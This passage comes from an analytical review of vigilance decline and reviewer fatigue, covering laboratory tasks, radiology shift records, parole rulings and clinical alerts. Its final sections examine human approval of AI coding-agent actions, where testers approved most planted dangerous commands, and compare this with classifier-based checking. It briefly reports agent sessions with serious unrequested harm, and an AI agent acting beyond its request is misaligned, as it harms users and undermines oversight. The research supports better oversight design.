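| Later, higher threshold | 7% | 31% | 69% | 99% |
| Later, worse discrimination | 31% | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| Later, more lapses | 13% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

An employer who tested this reviewer only with clear errors would see nearly the same decline in all three cases. The employer could distinguish the cases by adding some glaring errors and some sound outputs to the test.

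McCarley and Yamani compared 99 young adults' performance in the first and last parts of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes. Later studies have confirmed two of them. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, re-analysed data from 553 people who had taken a different attention test and found higher thresholds and more lapses but no loss of discrimination. They suspect that in McCarley and Yamani's task, which required participants to remember a standard, memory of the standard faded while perception stayed the same. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found no strong evidence for or against a loss of discrimination.

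The clearest result so far comes from McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. They gave 356 people a task designed to make discrimination fall, with moving visual noise and 40 cases a minute. Thresholds rose and lapses became more frequent, but the data provided decisive evidence against a loss of discrimination. They also re-analysed an earlier study that had seemed to show such a loss, and attributed its result to a badly specified model. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline in performance to a change in threshold.

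Most of these experiments use lights, shapes and distances. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a task closer to reading. They asked 200 people online to imagine they were cybersecurity officers, and analysed the results of 180. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether together they suggested normal or malicious activity. One case in five was malicious. Hit and false-alarm rates each fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of the 12-minute session, too little to count as a clear decline.

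In the model's estimates, lapses rose from about 5 to 7 percent of cases, and the chance of flagging a case during a lapse fell from 70 to 56 percent, while judgements on the other cases became slightly more accurate. If an attentive person catches 70 percent of targets, these changes in lapses and guesses lower the overall rate only from 70 to 69 percent. Twelve minutes is very short, so the result can't rule out a larger decline after an hour.

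### Radiologists reading test sets

Unlike students and online volunteers, radiologists are skilled at the tasks they are given. Their work is also more like reviewing AI output, since they search a complicated item for something wrong. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments in which qualified readers judged sets of medical images, combining two similar mammogram studies to give five data sets. Its summary table lists 8 to 22 readers in each data set, although the text describes 40 and 44 for the bone and CT studies.

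In the table below, specificity is the share of normal cases that readers correctly cleared. Changes in sensitivity and specificity from the start to the end of a session are in percentage points, and "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Images | Cases per session | Abnormal cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 | 41% | +15 | +8 | −16% |
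| Mammograms | 50 | 76% | −7 (n.s.) | +7 (n.s.) | −23% |
| Bone x-rays | 60 | 50% | −1 (n.s.) | +27 | −18% |
| Chest x-rays | 100 | 50% | −8 | +5 (n.s.) | Not recorded |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | 50% | −41 | +3 (n.s.) | −9% |

Readers sped up wherever the experimenters recorded times. In the three longest sessions, they also became less inclined to call a case abnormal. This was an improvement for bone x-rays, because readers wrongly flagged far fewer normal cases and missed hardly any more fractures. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that session length may explain why the shorter sessions showed no such shift. But both shorter sessions used mammograms, so the type of image could equally be the reason.

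The 41-point fall for CT scans is by far the largest. Readers rated 10 percent of abnormal scans as certainly clear in the first 25 cases and 41 percent in the last 25, which suggests that they increasingly missed the nodules entirely, rather than just becoming less sure about the ones they saw. The scans also scrolled past at a fixed speed, so a reader whose attention wandered for a few seconds could not slow down to make up for it.

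Eye-tracking in the 50-mammogram study showed that readers' eyes reached the abnormality as quickly at the end of the session as at the beginning, but readers spent about 0.6 seconds less looking at each location.

None of these experiments was designed to study time on task. Most used only a few different case orders, so a run of hard cases late in a session could look like a decline in the readers' performance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues chose the experiments because they had the raw data, and they did not correct for the number of statistical tests they ran. These problems do not easily explain the CT result, but it would be unwise to base a rota on the smaller results.

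### Supervising a machine that is usually right

A person who checks AI output has a reason to relax that Mackworth's participants lacked, because the system has already dealt with the case and is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this problem in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They ran two experiments with 40 people, each consisting of four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system detected a constant 87.5 or 56.25 percent of malfunctions for some participants, and switched between the two rates every ten minutes for others.

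After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very well whatever the system's reliability. These sessions were just as long, so time on task alone cannot explain the difference. People who also had to handle steering and fuel apparently stopped checking a system that behaved predictably and gave their attention to those other tasks.

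Someone who approves an AI agent's actions in between other work is in much the same position. A full-time reviewer is closer to the people who only monitored, but is probably less safe because they get fewer reminders to stay alert. Even the more reliable system in the experiment missed one malfunction in eight, so those people saw failures regularly.

Some recent research on fatigue and AI review uses simulated reviewers instead of people. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system to decide which images to hand to a simulated expert, whose accuracy changed with workload according to a formula. In one example, accuracy starts at 90 percent, rises to 100 as the expert warms up and then falls towards 70. They cite vigilance research for this pattern. However, their tired expert picks wrong answers at random,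 so false alarms rise along with misses, whereas people in most vigilance experiments make fewer false alarms over time.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

None of these experiments covers a full working shift. The closest that See describes is a study of 30 ships' officers, who worked two four-hour watches a day for eight days in a realistic bridge simulator. On a separate vigilance test, they reacted more slowly and had more lapses at the end of each watch than at the beginning. The test didn't measure how many hazards they missed during the watches.

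Performance doesn't always decline over time on more realistic tasks. In a study of North American air defence, researchers added simulated aircraft to the live radar picture, and operators' performance fell with time only on the midnight shift. In a 90-minute test of 42 professional camera operators, 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. In several experiments from the 1960s, described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours. They missed a fair number of targets throughout, but their detection rate hardly declined.

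In a laboratory, an experimenter can change only the speed of the cases or the timing of a break and so find out what causes a decline, which is rarely possible from records of ordinary work. But this control also removes much of what keeps reviewers careful. Participants in the cybersecurity task earned five dollars for about 25 minutes and knew that no real network was at risk. They also could not slow down for a difficult case or stop when they felt their attention slipping, and preventing people from managing their tiredness in these ways will tend to exaggerate its effects.

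Targets are also often too common. Researchers need many targets and false alarms to measure discrimination, so they make targets frequent and hard to recognise. The psychologist Harry Jerison objected in the 1970s that encouraging false alarms might mean the task no longer tested vigilance. In the radiology experiments, between 41 and 76 percent of cases were abnormal, whereas screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reasoned in 2014 that if vigilance or the rarity of targets explained their results, the changes should be larger in real clinics. Yet *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no fall in sensitivity among English screening experts who set their own pace and chose their own breaks.

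## Records of professional decisions over real working shifts

Radiology departments keep unusually detailed records of expert review. Software records the time of each decision, a second radiologist often checks the same images, and later diagnoses can reveal what the first radiologist missed. But the results conflict. In breast screening, readers' performance stays roughly steady over a couple of hours, while in emergency and hospital radiology most studies find more errors late in long shifts.

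### Two hours of mammograms

In English breast screening, two qualified readers, mostly radiologists and specially trained radiographers, decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. A 2024 study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed decisions by 360 readers about 1,069,566 women. For each decision, the researchers counted how many women's mammograms, up to 200, the reader had examined since their last break, defined as a gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 from symptoms within three years, so the researchers could estimate missed cancers as well as detected ones.

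Cancer detection and sensitivity did not change significantly over 200 consecutive cases, which take about two hours at the median speed of 36 seconds each. The recall rate fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent over those cases, and the average time per case fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference in recall rates would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled each year.

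The readers' decision threshold rose while their discrimination stayed about the same, so they had become more reluctant to recall women but no better at recognising cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers start with such a low threshold that raising it mostly spares women with minimal signs of disease from recall.

The study rules out a drop in cancer detection as large as the one in the laboratory test with CT scans, but it can't rule out a modest loss. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8 percent in the odds, with an interval from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 3 percent.

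The recall rate rose again after breaks, to about 5 percent at the start of a session after at least eight hours away, and to 4.7 percent when the researchers included breaks as short as 20 minutes. Readers fresh from a break recalled more healthy women, with no clear gain in cancers found, which suggests that tiredness was not the main problem. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that screening programmes let readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption and choose their own breaks. Rules for similar jobs are much stricter. European regulations limit continuous viewing by airport baggage screeners to about 20 minutes, and English guidance for cervical screening called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

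### Reversing the order

The order of cases could also lower the recall rate. If women with suspicious mammograms tended to come early in a session, readers would recall fewer women later even if they judged mammograms the same way throughout.

The researchers could check this because their data came from CO-OPS, a randomised trial described in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016). For each batch of mammograms, software randomly decided whether the two readers would view them in the same order or in opposite orders. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, two readers who use the same order will be at their worst on the same women's mammograms. With opposite orders, one reader sees first the mammograms that the other sees last, so the pair should disagree more often and find more cancers between them.

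Reading in opposite orders produced no clear increase in cancer detection or in disagreement between readers. Across 37,688 batches from 1,194,147 women, readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women with opposite orders and 0.87 percent with the same order. They disagreed about 3.43 percent of women with opposite orders and 3.48 percent with the same order. The lack of any increase in disagreement carries considerable weight because the trial's protocol, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, had identified disagreement as the more statistically powerful measure.

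However, half the batches covered 35 women or fewer, perhaps 20 to 40 minutes' work. In 30 of the 46 centres, the software also let the second reader see the first reader's decision. The trial is good evidence that a decline within a short batch does no measurable harm when two people read every case. It is much weaker evidence about long sessions or a reviewer who works alone.

For the 2024 study, the researchers joined consecutive batches into longer sessions. They used the reversed batches, in which the first reader began with the woman who would normally have come last, to check whether differences between the women explained the falling recall rate. If so, the rate should have risen in these batches, but it fell in both directions. The researchers also compared sessions of at least a given length, in case quick readers with low recall rates worked for longer, and found the same decline.

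Neither check removes the effect of readers choosing when to stop. A reader who felt tired after 60 cases and took a break is not in the figures for the 150th case. The late results come from people who felt able to continue, so these results may not hold for reviewers who have to finish a queue before they can rest.

### Norway and the missing cancers

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 Norwegian women. The 148 radiologists also worked in batches, and the researchers treated a gap of at least 15 minutes as the end of a batch. The table shows their adjusted estimates beside the English recall rates. The two countries' rates are not directly comparable, because a Norwegian false positive is a healthy woman whom one radiologist marked as at least slightly suspicious, even if colleagues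 later decided not to recall her.

| Cases since the last break | English recall rate | Norwegian false positives | Norwegian cancers detected per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (10th case in Norway) | 4.66% | 5.4% | 4.0 |
| 40th | 3.99% | 5.1% | 4.0 |
| 100th | 3.69% | 4.6% | 3.8 |
| 200th | 3.24% | 3.9% | 3.6 |

Between the 10th and 200th cases, the Norwegian radiologists wrongly flagged 15 fewer women per 1,000 and detected 0.4 fewer cancers. Their estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6 to 84.8 percent. Applying the signal detection formulas to these rates shows that almost all of the change is in the threshold, which rises from 0.21 to 0.37, while discrimination falls only from 2.83 to 2.80.

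The English and Norwegian results are also similar. Cancer detection fell by about 10 percent over 190 cases in Norway, and the best estimate for England is a fall of 8 percent over 200. Only one of the falls was statistically significant, but that alone doesn't mean the two results differ.

The fall in cancer detection in the Norwegian study may not be due to the radiologists, though. They detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three cases of a batch, but only 3.8 after the 66th case. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or first readers sometimes told the next reader which cases were suspicious, and that the next reader then read those first. This would leave fewer cancers for the rest of the batch. The researchers left the first three cases out of their adjusted estimates, but a fourth or fifth suspicious case could still have affected the results.

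The numbers of missed cancers support the same conclusion. If cancers were spread evenly through the batches, every cancer that one radiologist stopped detecting should have been recorded as a miss, provided the other radiologist still detected it. Detected cancers fell by 0.4 per 1,000 readings, but recorded misses rose by only 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.69. Either there were fewer cancers among the later cases or both radiologists missed the same ones, which is possible because they usually read in the same order. The Norwegian data did not include cancers that appeared after screening, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

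### The Israeli parole judges

Case order is also central to a dispute about a famous study of tired decision-makers. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then increasingly choose the easy option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

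In a reply published the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the cases did not come in random order. People who worked in the system told them that the parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their own sample, about 15 percent of those prisoners succeeded, compared with about 35 percent of prisoners with lawyers. Judges would therefore seem to grow harsher before each break even if they never tired.

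That gap is too small to explain the whole fall in the rate from 65 percent to nearly zero, and Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern persisted when they took lawyers into account. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, proposed another mechanism, based on case length. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. If judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals. Glöckner's simulations of this behaviour produced a substantial decline in favourable rulings without assuming any fatigue.

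Judges may still tire, but the effect can't be measured from the parole records because nobody randomly reversed the order of the cases as the CO-OPS researchers did. A company would have the same problem measuring fatigue if its AI system sent reviewers the most doubtful outputs first.

### Errors late in long shifts

*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of whole shifts. It examined a year of records from a teleradiology company, whose radiologists read scans for hospitals remotely. Second readers and internal checks found 4,294 major errors in 2,922,377 examinations, or 0.15 percent. According to the abstract, significantly more errors occurred late in shifts than early, peaking between 10 and 12 hours into the shift.

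Error counts for a given hour are hard to interpret without the number of cases read in that hour. In *Correction*, a correction to a study of fracture x-rays, Huhtanen interprets the fact that 18 percent of missed diagnoses occurred between 3 and 5 pm as a sign of fatigue. But if radiologists also read 18 percent of the x-rays in those two hours, their rate of missed diagnoses was no higher than at other times.

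Hanna and colleagues' figures on busy shifts have a similar problem. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, against 68 for all shifts. This seems to show that heavy workloads cause errors, but a radiologist who reads twice as many scans has twice as many chances to make one. Suppose every examination carried the same small risk of error, however long or busy the shift. The chance that a shift contained an error would then be proportional to its number of examinations, and the average size of the shifts with errors would be

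mean + variance / mean = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121

The actual average of 119 is almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce. The same is true of shift length. Health Imaging reports that shifts with errors averaged 8.97 hours and shifts without errors 7.98, and a constant rate would give about 8.9 hours for the shifts with errors. These averages therefore provide no evidence that longer or busier shifts raise the risk of error in each examination.

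The peak after the tenth hour is harder to explain away, because many shifts end before then and fewer radiologists are still reading. But the timing is in doubt, because the abstract gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift at which errors occurred, and Health Imaging gives the same number as the average length of those shifts. Both can be right only if nearly every error happened at the end of a shift. A count of examinations for each hour would settle the question.

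An earlier study from the same company does have such a count. Michel and Shields (2010), in *Assessment of Interpretation Accuracy as a Function of Timing during Radiologists' Shift*, followed 19 radiologists who worked from 9 pm to 7 am for seven nights in a row. Reviewers upheld 167 discrepancies among 60,816 cases from the first two hours (0.27 percent) and 208 among 61,595 cases from the last two (0.34 percent). Michel and Shields, who both worked for the company, concluded that accuracy did not suffer, but the 23 percent rise in the rate would just reach statistical significance if the cases were independent. The increase should be taken seriously, although it amounts to only about six extra discrepancies per 10,000 cases.

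Error rates rise more sharply among doctors in training. Ruutiainen and colleagues checked 8,062 preliminary reports by ten residents on 12-hour night shifts and found 79 major discrepancies. Health Imaging reports no significant differences during the first ten hours, but 29 percent of these errors came in the final two. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) gives the error rates as 2 percent in the last two hours and 1 percent earlier, so a rush of cases at the end can't explain the increase. However, the finding is based on only about 23 late errors.

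The hospital then cut the night shift from 12 to 10 hours. Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon (2011), in *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*, report that this lowered the overall rate of major discrepancies and halved the rate for CT scans, from 2.2 to 1.1 percent. The CT rate still rose to 1.7 percent in the final two hours. Those hours had not stood out when the shift lasted 12 hours, which suggests that something about the end of a shift matters besides the number of hours worked. Residents may hurry to clear their lists before they hand over. Because the study only compared results before and after the change, other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement.

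### More scans in the same shift

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, accounted for unequal exposure by dividing errors by the number of scans. They found 643 errors in more than 250,000 CT and MRI scans at one US hospital. The error rate was 1.59 per 1,000 scans on shifts with up to 26 scans and 2.58 on busier ones.

Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cut-off of 26 scans by trying every possible one and keeping the one with the strongest statistical result, which tends to exaggerate the difference. The general pattern holds with other cut-offs, where the rate rose from 1.34 on shifts of up to 19 scans to 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. It dropped to 2.07 on shifts of 91 or more, but there were few of those.

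These rates don't show when in the shift the errors occurred. A radiologist with 20 scans in a nine-hour shift has 27 minutes for each, while one with 80 has less than seven. The first scan of a busy day may be as rushed as the last, so haste alone could explain the whole pattern. Busy shifts may also have had a larger share of simple scans. If so, the comparison probably understates the effect of workload. A cap on scans per shift could help whether the cause is haste or fatigue, but if it is haste, extra breaks in the same shift would make the problem worse by leaving less time for each scan.

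### Nights, weeks and lost sleep

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 scans of the abdomen and pelvis that 32 radiologists in advanced training read outside normal hours. Attending physicians reviewed every scan, so errors were checked consistently across the full set. The radiologists made clinically important errors on 2.0 percent of the scans they read during the day and 3.0 percent of those they read at night. Within night assignments, the rate rose from 2.5 percent in the first half to 3.7 percent in the second. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift*, the night work was less intense than the day work, and the researchers suspected that disrupted sleep was the cause of the errors.

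A controlled comparison supports that suspicion. In an experiment that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, 12 radiologists judged bone x-rays once during the day and once after a night shift. Their diagnostic accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.806 after the night shift, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025), in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, add that their average time per case rose from 24.8 to 35.9 seconds. This looks like a different condition from that of readers in a long screening session, who get faster and more reluctant to flag anything.

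An ordinary working day has a smaller and less consistent effect. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe three experiments on how a day in the clinic affects radiologists. In the first, accuracy on bone fractures fell from 0.885 to 0.852 after the day's work. In the second, on nodules in chest CT scans, only the residents got worse, from 79 to 75 percent. The third compared tired radiologists with a rested group, and both groups did equally well at finding major fractures.

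In large collections of records, the difference between day and night can be tiny. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, found significantly more major discrepancies overnight. But Aquino and colleagues report that the rates for ordinary x-rays, ultrasound and CT were 0.13 percent by day and 0.14 percent overnight. The difference was larger for MRI and scans of blood vessels, with rates of 0.15 percent by day and 0.23 percent overnight.

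Vosshenrich and colleagues used software at University Hospital Basel to compare radiology residents' draft reports, word by word, with the versions that senior radiologists approved (RSNA, *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*). The drafts and final reports became less similar over the workday and the workweek (Health Imaging, *Workload fatigue is harming radiology residents’ reporting*). The researchers attribute this to fatigue and suggest that breaks may help residents recover. However, the software counted changed words, so it could not distinguish correcting a missed fracture from rewording a clumsy sentence.

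Studies at other hospitals have found no increase in errors at night. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, studied 8,338 emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists in Shanghai drafted and senior radiologists corrected. The seniors corrected 25.1 percent of day-shift reports and 21.9 percent of night-shift reports in ways that could affect treatment, a difference that was not significant. The rate fell as shifts went on, from 28.9 to 22.2 percent during the day and from 22.9 to 19.0 percent at night.

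Wu and colleagues offer several explanations. The juniors had at least 24 hours' rest before a night shift, and their load dropped from about 30 reports an hour before 2 am to about 10 afterwards. They may also have warmed up as the shift went on. But the seniors were on shift too, and if they checked less carefully as they tired, they would make fewer corrections even if the drafts got worse.

Aquino and colleagues describe another exception, a study of pediatric radiologists by Sammer et al. Peers identified the most cases to learn from among those read between 5 and 10 pm and the fewest among those read between 10 pm and 7 am, even though the night radiologists had the highest volume. People who choose regular night work may tolerate it better than those who rotate through it.

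### How far the findings fit together

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from comparing different time scales. The 200th mammogram comes about two hours into a session, whereas the clearest increases in error come near the end of shifts of ten hours or more, so both findings can be true of the same reader.

Control over the work probably explains some of the remaining difference. Screening readers set their own pace, while emergency radiologists have to keep up with the cases that arrive. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) cite, some baggage screeners worked the usual 20 minutes, while others worked for up to an hour and took breaks when they wanted. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. But detection declined over time when bags came through at a high rate, which suggests that choosing one's own breaks protects less under pressure.

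Sleep loss is the most likely reason night work differs from a long daytime session. It would explain why radiologists made more errors at night despite a lighter workload, and why well-rested juniors in Shanghai might not make more errors at night.

Different ways of counting errors could also make the same rise in threshold look like an improvement in one setting and a decline in another. A screening programme counts every healthy woman it recalls, so it would record a large drop in false alarms and perhaps a small rise in missed cancers. A hospital that learns about errors mostly from missed injuries and tumours would record the extra misses but few of the avoided false alarms. None of the large shift studies reports discrimination and threshold separately, so this explanation remains untested for long shifts.

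Recall falls within a session, but RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes a study of more than 97,000 breast examinations in which Bernstein and colleagues found that the odds of recall rose with every hour of the day. In England, women whose mammograms were read between 5 pm and 1 am were 7 percent more likely to be recalled, with no significant difference in cancers found. But in an earlier Norwegian study cited by Backmann and colleagues, sensitivity and false alarms both fell over the day. A threshold that rises within each session and resets at each break can't explain a downward drift over the day in one country and an upward drift in another.

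The records also can't separate the effect of hours worked from the effect of time of day. To tell these apart, a hospital would have to randomly stagger the start of its night shifts, so that some radiologists reached 5 am after two hours of work and others after eight.

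## Studies of people reviewing machine output in deployed systems

Most of the radiologists in those records read whatever scans the day's patients needed. When software produces the items to check, its designers also influence how many there are and how many are worth checking. In several studies of such systems, people checked a smaller share of items carefully as the number of items grew. Fatigue is one possible reason, but few of these studies recorded how long anyone had been working.

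### Reminders and drug alerts in clinics

Electronic health records interrupt clinicians with warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests or vaccines. Clinicians override most of the warnings, and people usually blame alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for this fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Under the overload hypothesis, clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, and useless alerts make the sorting harder. Under the desensitisation hypothesis, clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to seeing it. Designers would address overload by cutting useless alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

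The data cover January 2010 to June 2013 at a network of health centres in and around New York City. During 430,803 visits, 112 primary-care clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

To test the overload hypothesis, the researchers compared clinicians' average acceptance rates with their number of visits per year, how ill their patients were, and how many alerts they received per visit. They also counted repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. They used repeats as a proxy for useless alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to read by hand. Acceptance of reminders was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in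 the share of repeats. The number of visits per year made no clear difference.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Only one showed an early peak followed by a drop. It was for flu vaccination in people over 65, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The data therefore support overload more than desensitisation, though six reminders are a small sample. An earlier study they cite did find desensitisation. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

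The 30 percent figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, so it doesn't show what would happen if the software added a reminder to a given visit. If an added reminder did cut acceptance by 30 percent, a clinician who accepted 20 percent of three reminders per visit would accept 14 percent of four. The average number accepted per visit would fall slightly, from 0.6 to 0.56, as it might if clinicians had a fixed amount of attention for reminders at each visit.

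The finding about yearly visits is weak evidence about fatigue, because the number of visits depends heavily on how many days a clinician works. A doctor who accepts reminders in the morning and dismisses them by late afternoon would still have an unremarkable average. Some evidence also suggests that clinicians had reasons for their overrides, though nobody checked which overrides were mistakes. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 88 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted the first one.

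### When most alerts are false

Continuous monitoring of patients creates a similar problem on hospital wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) lists alarm overload among the difficulties for nurses. Analysts in security operations centres also face this problem when they sort alerts from software that monitors an organisation's network for intruders. Many of these alerts have an innocent cause, such as an employee logging in while travelling.

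Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alerts a day, ten of which are real attacks, and a proper investigation takes ten minutes. Five analysts on eight-hour shifts could investigate at most 240 alerts, so even a well-rested team would have to dismiss about three-quarters of them at a glance. The share of alerts that the team dismisses is therefore a poor measure of how tired it is. A manager would learn more by having someone investigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts to see how many were real attacks.

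Useless alerts can also change how people treat useful ones. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to alerts about as often as they turn out to matter. If 1 percent of alerts were real attacks, an analyst who did this without telling the alerts apart would investigate 1 percent of them and find about one attack in a hundred. Removing useless alerts should help, but perhaps not by much. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts.

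### Approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before each action unless they changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

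People also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 percent. Meanwhile, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 percent among people with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

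Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. But the interruptions are weak evidence that users would notice a dangerous command. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more to begin with.

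*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares each reviewer's early decisions with the same person's later ones. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. Some of these people's reviews spanned as much as 178 days, during which the agents may have improved and reviewers may have learned which changes were safe. This is a different process from tiring during an afternoon.

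### Fatigue or justified trust

A high approval rate can't show whether reviewers are worn out or right to trust the agent. In a hypothetical case, three reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but imperfect | 8 of 10 | 22 of 990 | 97% |
| Barely looking | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |
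| Perfect | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |

The first two have the same approval rate, and the perfect reviewer has the highest. Approving without reading can be sensible if nearly every command is safe and mistakes are easy to undo. Reading 300 requests at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for a task. The rejections suggest that users haven't become too exhausted to ever disagree with the agent. The difference between the rates doesn't prove that people are careless with permissions, because users can reject a plan when they would prefer another approach, while a routine command to list files gives them nothing to object to.

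Planted test cases are better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the request.

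Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The decline looks like fatigue or habit. But testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start, so most of their tendency to approve was present before the requests had piled up. Perhaps they had brought the habit from their own work, or saw little reason for care in a test environment where their own projects weren't at risk.

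The decline has other possible explanations. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth request, which would lower the figure for late requests even if no individual tester's performance changed. Anthropic also does not report how many safe commands testers refused, so we can't tell whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just less willing to refuse any command. Anthropic also counts requests rather than minutes.

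Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, including 800 that testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Having both check every command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6 percent. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems. It also compared real sessions, and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because a safety system had already flagged all of these sessions and users had chosen the mode themselves.

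A developer could test whether fatigue, habit or well-founded trust explains reviewers' approvals by planting dangerous commands at random points in long sessions, including just after breaks. Tired reviewers should catch more of them after a rest. Reviewers acting from habit would gain little from a rest but might notice a request that looked different from usual. Those who trusted the agent for good reason should still refuse the kinds of command it tends to get wrong.

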